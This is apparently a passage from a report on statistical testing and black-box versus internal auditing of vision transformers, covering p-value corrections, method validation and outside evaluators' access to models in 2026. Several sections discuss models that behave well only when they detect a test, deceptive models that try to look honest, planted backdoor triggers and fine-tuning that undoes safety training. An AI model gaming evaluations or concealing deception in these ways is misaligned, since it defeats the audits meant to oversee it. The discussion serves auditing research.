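With 2,879 shuffles, a head passes only if no shuffled result is as extreme as the real one, while with 28,799 it can pass with up to nine such results.

The investigator needs less computation if they apply each shuffle to all the heads at once and record only the largest of the 144 statistics. They then compare each head's real statistic with these maxima. This also limits the probability of any false finding to 5%. In principle, 19 shuffles are enough, though a few hundred would give a more stable result.

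The test used by Méloux and colleagues is valid with any number of random copies, as they say, but using few copies limits how low the p-value can go. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. This is below 0.05, but testing all 12 of BERT's layers lowers the Bonferroni threshold to 0.0042, so no layer could have passed, however good its probe was. Meeting that threshold requires at least 239 copies. With 20 copies, the p-value would also be 0.048 whether the trained network beat every copy slightly or by 25 standard deviations, so investigators should report the size of the effect too.

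Bonferroni can miss many real effects. False-discovery-rate control is less strict, because it limits the expected share of false findings among those that pass. The usual version, due to Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $k$-th with $0.05k/m$. It finds the largest $k$ for which the p-value is within its limit, and accepts that result and all those above it. Suppose an investigator tests ten heads:

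| Rank | p-value | Limit, 0.05 × rank / 10 | Within its limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | No |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 to 10 | Above 0.2 | 0.035 to 0.050 | No |

Without correction, six heads pass. With the Bonferroni correction, which sets the threshold at 0.005, only the first passes. With Benjamini–Hochberg, the first five pass. The third is above its own limit but still passes because the fifth is within its limit.

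This method suits a search for heads to study further, where one false lead in twenty does little harm. The Bonferroni correction is safer if the final report will name a single head as the cause of a behaviour.

The investigator has to count every test, including those left out of the report. Scoring 144 heads for each of 1,000 ImageNet classes takes 144,000 tests, which would produce about 7,200 false findings at p < 0.05. A Bonferroni correction would then require almost 2.9 million shuffles for each test.

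### Repeating the test on fresh images

Choosing the head with the largest measured drop in accuracy exaggerates its effect. Suppose none of a model's 144 heads matters, but each measured drop has a random error with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the largest drop will be about 2.6 points on average, even though the expected drop for that head on new images is zero.

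An investigator can use half of the images to choose a head and the other half to test it. The second half involves only one test, so the significance threshold can stay at 0.05. This works only if the investigator doesn't choose another head when the first one fails.

If the claim is general, the new images should also come from different sources. More photographs of swimming ducks, for example, would never show that the head described earlier detects water. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that studies often present carefully selected examples or samples from a narrow range.

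Méloux and colleagues also recommend bootstrapping, which is drawing random samples from the existing images, with repeats allowed, and redoing the analysis on each sample. This shows how much the result depends on which images were used, and it can reuse saved activations. But it can't replace new images, because every sample comes from the original collection and shares its flaws.

### Testing the procedure on known models

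A procedure can give consistent answers and still be wrong, so the investigator should also run it on models for which the right answer is already known. The best example for ViTs is the patch-size sweep, which gave the right answer for all three open models that Hu and colleagues tested.

Three successes are encouraging but don't establish a high success rate. A method that works only 37% of the time would get three models right in a row about 5% of the time. To rule out a success rate below 95% by the same standard, an investigator would need to get 59 models right in a row, and the models would have to be different enough to count as separate tests.

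The test models should include some in which the method should find nothing. It found a patch size for all seven models in the patch-size experiments, so those results provide little evidence of how often it would find one that doesn't exist. The closest check was the first sweep of InternVL 3.5, which correctly showed no period because the model resizes its images.

When the true features of real models are unknown, researchers can test a method on artificial data built from known features. Korznikov and colleagues generated vectors of 100 numbers, each the sum of about 20 features from a set of 3,200. They tested whether four types of sparse autoencoder could recover the features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the autoencoders explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them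 among the most common.

The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43% of the features in the more realistic case and 99.9% when all features were equally common. This is the type described earlier for ViTs, so the result is less discouraging for that work. Artificial data can only show that a method fails under known conditions. The features in this data occurred independently of one another, but those in a trained ViT probably don't.

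### When no candidate wins

Sometimes several explanations fit the data equally well. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting all of them instead of choosing one. They describe a network with two pathways, each sufficient to produce the behaviour, so an explanation that includes either pathway alone reproduces the output. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple.

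A different experiment, removing one pathway at a time, can sometimes settle the question. If the behaviour survives each removal, neither pathway is solely responsible for it, and the remaining explanation is that either one is enough. Méloux and colleagues warn that in larger networks, where backups may work only in some contexts, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

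An investigator with black-box access may not be able to run such an experiment. When Hu and colleagues compared four candidate internal resolutions for GPT-4o, 512 pixels won and the other three were nearly tied. If 512 had not been on the list, the right conclusion would have been that the test could not choose among the remaining three. Picking the one with the most wins would have given a definite but wrong answer.

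A tie alone does not prove that the answer is unidentifiable. There may be too few images, in which case more queries will separate the candidates, or the true answer may be missing from the list, as in this example. Proving that an answer is strictly unidentifiable takes a mathematical argument, such as the one about two heads with the same $W$. Without one, the investigator should list the remaining candidates and state how many images and which kinds of query failed to separate them.

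## The case for and against studying models from outside

Researchers disagree about how much they can learn about a model just by sending it inputs and reading its outputs. Supporters of this approach argue that many deployed models are closed, that the same method can work on many architectures, that users encounter a model through its behaviour, and that complex systems are often easier to describe statistically than part by part.

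### Many deployed models are closed

Most people outside an AI company can study its models only by querying them. Querying also has an advantage over invited audits, because the developer doesn't choose the investigator, the questions or the results that get published.

But developers choose whether to keep a model closed, and they could open it to auditors without releasing it. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to do this. Auditors could write tests with full access to a mock version of the model, then submit them to run on the real one. They could also work at the developer's offices, much as more than 300 International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities. If auditors accept query access alone, companies have less reason to offer more. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's draft AI Act, Google claimed that methods such as input/output auditing would always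 be better than access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

These arrangements would probably cover only a few approved organisations, even if developers adopted them. A journalist or university group studying a commercial image encoder would still depend on queries, so black-box methods are necessary even though they are not sufficient on their own.

### One method for many architectures

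A test that uses only images and answers doesn't depend on the model's code. RISE's image masking works with both convolutional networks and ViTs, and the patch-size sweep worked on models from four developers. An auditor can also repeat a test after the developer replaces the model and compare the results.

However, a method that runs on every model may not measure the same thing in each. Black patches distorted the predictions of a ResNet-50 more than those of ViTs, so a masking experiment could make two models look different even if they relied on the same parts of a photograph. Methods that use a model's internals can also cover several architectures, as COAR did by scoring the components of convolutional networks, a ViT and language models.

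Outside methods can also be a slow substitute for inside ones. Casper and colleagues point out that some black-box attacks use many queries to estimate gradients that the weights would provide directly. Reverse correlation with pixel noise also estimates gradients this way and can take over a million queries, while someone with the weights can compute the gradient for a photograph in one pass through the network and back. For other black-box attacks, including some of the most effective ones on GPT-4 and Claude 2, researchers designed the inputs using the weights of open models.

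An investigator can reduce the first problem by testing a method on open models with several architectures. These tests are good evidence only if the closed model resembles the open ones.

### Behaviour is what users meet

If a system mislabels someone's photograph, the label matters to that person regardless of which attention heads produced it. A single wrong answer also proves that the model can fail, even without a theory of how it works. Claims about internals need evidence from outputs too. Balasubramanian and colleagues, for example, checked their "location" heads by showing that removing the information in those heads changed the classifier's answers.

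The main objection is that an auditor sees only how a model behaves during the audit. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. They add that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have biased reasoning.

Choosing better inputs can answer part of this objection. For example, a tester without access to a bird classifier's internals can find out whether it relies on backgrounds by showing it pictures of water birds on land. Studying the internals then shows where the classifier represents the background and provides a way to remove that information.

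New inputs help less if the model can recognise a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this problem, called evaluation awareness, as one reason why testing a finished model is not enough. The problem mainly concerns language models and agents, which may behave well only when they detect a test, and there is no obvious reason to expect this of an ordinary image classifier.

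### Complex systems

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argues against trying to explain a model through its individual neurons and circuits. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracking every molecule, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott think large neural networks are similar complex systems, in which a huge number of weak, nonlinear connections produce behaviour that no single part has.

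They also argue that any explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind must leave out unusual cases, which are often where the risks are. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while such an explanation takes up perhaps a kilobyte. If it were complete, a far smaller model could do the same work.

Hendrycks and Hiscott add that interpretability has a poor record, and describe its overall returns as "roughly nonexistent". In one project, researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter language model that were involved in a single task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. At Google DeepMind, sparse autoencoders were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

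This view is too pessimistic for vision transformers. Shah and colleagues, for example, made a CLIP model much more accurate on pictures with misleading words by switching off a few of its parts. The compression argument is also weaker when the investigator wants to answer only one question, such as whether a classifier uses the background, because that doesn't require a summary of the whole network.

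Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which looks for meaningful patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them. They have used it themselves, for example to make models more honest. It requires reading and changing activations, which a black-box investigator can't do. Their argument supports describing a model at a coarser level, whether the data come from inside or outside, but they don't argue for relying on queries alone. Their warning about unusual cases also applies to outside methods, since an average over thousands of masks can hide a rare failure.

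### Different mechanisms behind the same answers

One argument against relying on queries is that models can give the same answers for different reasons, so even unlimited queries cannot always show how computation is divided among attention heads. A defender of black-box methods could reply that a difference no query can detect will never affect a user, which is true as long as nobody changes the model.

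Suppose two vision-language models refuse to explain how to make a weapon from the materials in a photograph. One never learned how, while the other learned but was trained to refuse. Their answers may be identical. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model on a few harmful examples can almost entirely undo its safety training. Such fine-tuning could make the second model dangerous, while the first would still lack the knowledge. An auditor who can fine-tune the models could discover this difference before an attacker does.

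A refusal might come from a filter rather than the model. Casper and colleagues note that an auditor with black-box access can't study a service's input and output filters separately from the model. If the developer later offers the same model without the filter, the earlier audit provides little evidence about its safety.

### Inputs that nobody has tested

If a classifier makes no serious errors on 10,000 randomly chosen photographs, the investigator can be 95% confident that its rate of serious errors is below about 3 in 10,000. A service that processes a million similar photographs a day could still make 300 such errors daily.

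This limit applies only to photographs like those in the test. Someone may have trained the model to give a wrong answer when a certain 5 by 5 pattern of black and white pixels appears in one corner. Random black and white noise would match that pattern only about once in $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) images. Borji and Lin did reveal a hidden cross by averaging noise images, probably because even partial matches affected their network's answers. A trigger that required an exact match would be much harder to find.

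Casper and colleagues conclude that black-box tests can show that failures exist but cannot rule them out without further assumptions. They think internal access could provide evidence that a failure is absent. Their example is a language model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, this would be stronger evidence against such flattery than any set of sample conversations.

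An auditor can try only some classifiers, and a simple one may miss information that the model stores in a complicated form. Even when a classifier finds the information, the model may not use it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect and that nobody knows how to scale a thorough analysis to large models.

"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" accepts that black-box testing has some use, but concludes that auditors should disclose what access they had, and that access to a model's internals and to information about its development allows much more scrutiny. Information about development can matter as much as access to internals. For example, researchers found child-abuse material in widely used training datasets by examining the data. Querying the models or inspecting their weights would not have shown this directly.

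### The argument for looking inside

Li and Janson also mention the limits of queries, but only to motivate their work on ablation. They write that with black-box access "it can be difficult to evaluate a model's internal logic", a modest claim that their experiments don't test. Their results also show that internal access can mislead, since most of the damage older ablation methods measured came from the replacement values.

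Developers don't design a model's internal mechanisms, which emerge in training. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that developers therefore can't reliably predict harmful behaviour or rule it out. Testers can find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, only by trying it, but seeing the model's internals might let developers block jailbreaks systematically. Amodei also notes that the law requires some decisions, such as those on mortgages, to be explainable, so opaque models can't be used for them.

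The case against studying models from outside is strongest when the concern is deception. A deceptive model would try to look honest, so Amodei compares testing its behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be of some use, but they are clearly unreliable.

Amodei's evidence that interpretability can solve this problem is more limited. In one experiment at Anthropic, a team gave a model a flaw and asked other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This shows that the tools can be useful, but not that they were necessary.

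Studying a model's internals can also miss problems, just as black-box tests can miss problems on untested inputs. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the known features are at most about 3% of the total, and failing to find one for deception would be weak evidence that none exists. In 2025, Amodei expected a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems by 2027. No published work on vision transformers comes close to that standard.

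Hendrycks and Hiscott disagree with Amodei about whether to study circuits or broader patterns of activity, but all three agree that researchers should look inside models. Both sides have a stake in the answer. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend a method they have worked on, and Amodei says Anthropic will try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability.

### Scrutiny and trade secrets

The information that helps an outsider check a model can also help a competitor copy it. If a language model gives a harmful one-word answer 1% of the time, estimating this rate from sampled answers with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 9,900 queries. If the service returns the answer's log-probability, one query is enough. But log-probabilities can reveal a model's width, as Charnock and colleagues point out.

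An auditor can learn even more from activations. An auditor who can read a ViT-B/16's tokens just before the first layer could send an image, change a different colour value in each patch and send it again. The change in each token reveals one column of the embedding matrix. With 196 patches per image, four altered images are enough to recover all 768 columns, or 589,824 weights. This example is a derivation, not a published attack, and the matrix is under 1% of the model. It illustrates a warning from Casper and colleagues that auditors can sometimes reconstruct weights even when the developer keeps them on its own servers.

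A service could reduce the leak by returning only the result of an analysis, such as the accuracy of a probe or the effect of switching off a head. That would answer many of an auditor's questions, but the auditor would have to trust the service to run the analysis correctly.

Defences against extraction can hinder honest investigators. A limit on long series of similar images would stop a patch-size sweep, but it would also stop RISE, which needs thousands of masked copies of one photograph. Random preprocessing would add noise to both. The developer could exempt approved auditors from these defences, but it would then decide who may investigate, and the auditors would be testing a different service from the one the public uses.

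Protecting a model's weights is a much better reason to restrict access than hiding its patch size. Stolen weights would let a competitor run the model without paying to train it, and could let others misuse it. A competitor gains little from learning that a model has 16-pixel patches, because that size is common.

Auditors who see more of a developer's secrets could leak more of them. Charnock and colleagues mention that evaluators who work with several companies might carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues say employees may be a greater risk, because developers regularly try to recruit researchers from their competitors. Both papers suggest safeguards from other industries, such as confidentiality agreements and secure rooms at the developer's offices.

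These safeguards let an auditor see the evidence, but the public may still have to take the conclusions on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a recent example. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

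### What outside evaluators can see now

Evaluators' access to models has grown quickly in 2026. In January, Charnock and colleagues wrote that companies often limited evaluators to black-box access. Evaluators had one week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the EU's code of practice calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. From February, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

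In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and offices. "Employee-like" access does not necessarily include permission to read activations or weights, because a company can restrict these even among its own staff.

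The new terms are a clear change from the earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was published five days after the announcement but arranged before it. The review relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Under these terms, assessors may get source code, training data and model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights), depending on the evaluation. But an assessor may be able to run a checkpoint without reading or copying the weights. METR's terms, for example, mention sampling from checkpoints.

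Goodfire, an interpretability company that will "analyze model internals", is the assessor that most clearly has access to activations. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Goodfire may therefore contribute the least to public scrutiny of all the assessors, despite its access to internals.

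The other assessors will mostly study behaviour, training and safeguards. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models and their unedited reasoning, which Transluce says is not comparable to employee-like access. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will report which access requests OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions, the kind of disclosure Casper and colleagues called for.

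Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said these terms fall short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

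OpenAI's programme is about alignment and safeguards, and none of the four assessments focuses on image encoders. For now, an independent researcher who wants to study the vision transformer inside a closed commercial model has to use queries.
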